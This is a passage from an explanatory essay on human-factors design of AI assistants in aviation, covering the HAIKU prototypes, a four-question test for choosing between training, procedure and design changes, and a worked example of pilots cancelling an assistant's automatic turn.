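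Kirwan accepts part of the objection to training, agreeing that no amount of theoretical training will let pilots follow how an AI reached its answer unless the system itself gives some explanation. This seems right for large networks, so a course has to concentrate on the system's limits and permissions unless the designer provides an explanation.

HAIKU tried the requirements on three prototypes: a startle assistant, which directs the pilot's attention to particular instruments, a diversion assistant, and an assistant for remote control towers. People remain in charge of all three, but the tower assistant can take certain actions unless the controller vetoes them. A designer could therefore truthfully tell pilots and controllers that they are in charge, and still leave controllers with the false belief that the assistant won't act unless they respond.

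The first trials suggest that design teams can use the requirements at different stages of development and find them acceptable, but they don't show that pilots make fewer mistakes with the resulting systems. To find out, simulator tests would have to compare versions of an assistant designed with and without the requirements.

### Choosing a remedy

An airline or manufacturer could choose between training, a new procedure and a new design by asking four questions in order. Nobody has validated this proposed test.

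| Question | If the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Do the people who wrote the procedure all give the same answer about whose command governs? | Change the procedure |
| Can instructors who know about the conflict recognise it from the displays and respond in time? | Change the design |
| Do ordinary pilots still respond correctly in a surprise test six months after training? | Change the procedure or the design, or train more often if a refresher lasts |
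| Can the crew recover if a trained pilot still gets it wrong? | Change the design, even if training works well |

If every answer is yes, training is probably enough.

Suppose an AI assistant proposes a new route and turns the aircraft after 30 seconds unless a pilot cancels. The people who wrote the procedure all agree that either pilot may cancel. But when ten instructors try it in the simulator, four lose sight of the countdown after opening another page. If instructors can't keep track of the countdown, more training is unlikely to help, so the manufacturer moves it to the main display.

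The airline then trains 40 pilots. In a surprise test the same week, 38 of them cancel an unsuitable turn in time. Six months later only 29 do, so the error rate has risen from 5 percent to about 28 percent. If unsuitable proposals come up on one flight in 10,000 and the airline operates 500,000 flights a year, its pilots face 50 a year. They would miss two or three of these at the first error rate and about 14 at the second.

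The airline could repeat the training more often, or the manufacturer could make the assistant wait for approval. Waiting would eliminate this mistake, but the assistant could not help a crew that was unable to respond. The fourth question helps decide between these options. In cruise, the crew can usually reverse an unwanted turn, so frequent training might be acceptable. Near mountains, they may not have time, so the assistant should wait for approval there unless it has good evidence that the crew is incapacitated.

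Better experiments would make these choices easier. Researchers could complete Feary and colleagues' design by testing four groups of pilots: one with neither training nor a new display, one with only the training, one with only the display, and one with both. This would show whether the display works without the training. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 40 percent to 20 percent, researchers would need about 80 pilots in each group, whereas Feary and colleagues had 27 in total.

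A design change can take years to reach every aircraft. Until then, an airline can train its pilots, restrict when they use the function or switch it off. Switching it off is safest if the crew can manage without it. If the airline relies on training, it should also set a date for installing the fix, because China Airlines had not yet modified its A300s when the Nagoya accident happened.
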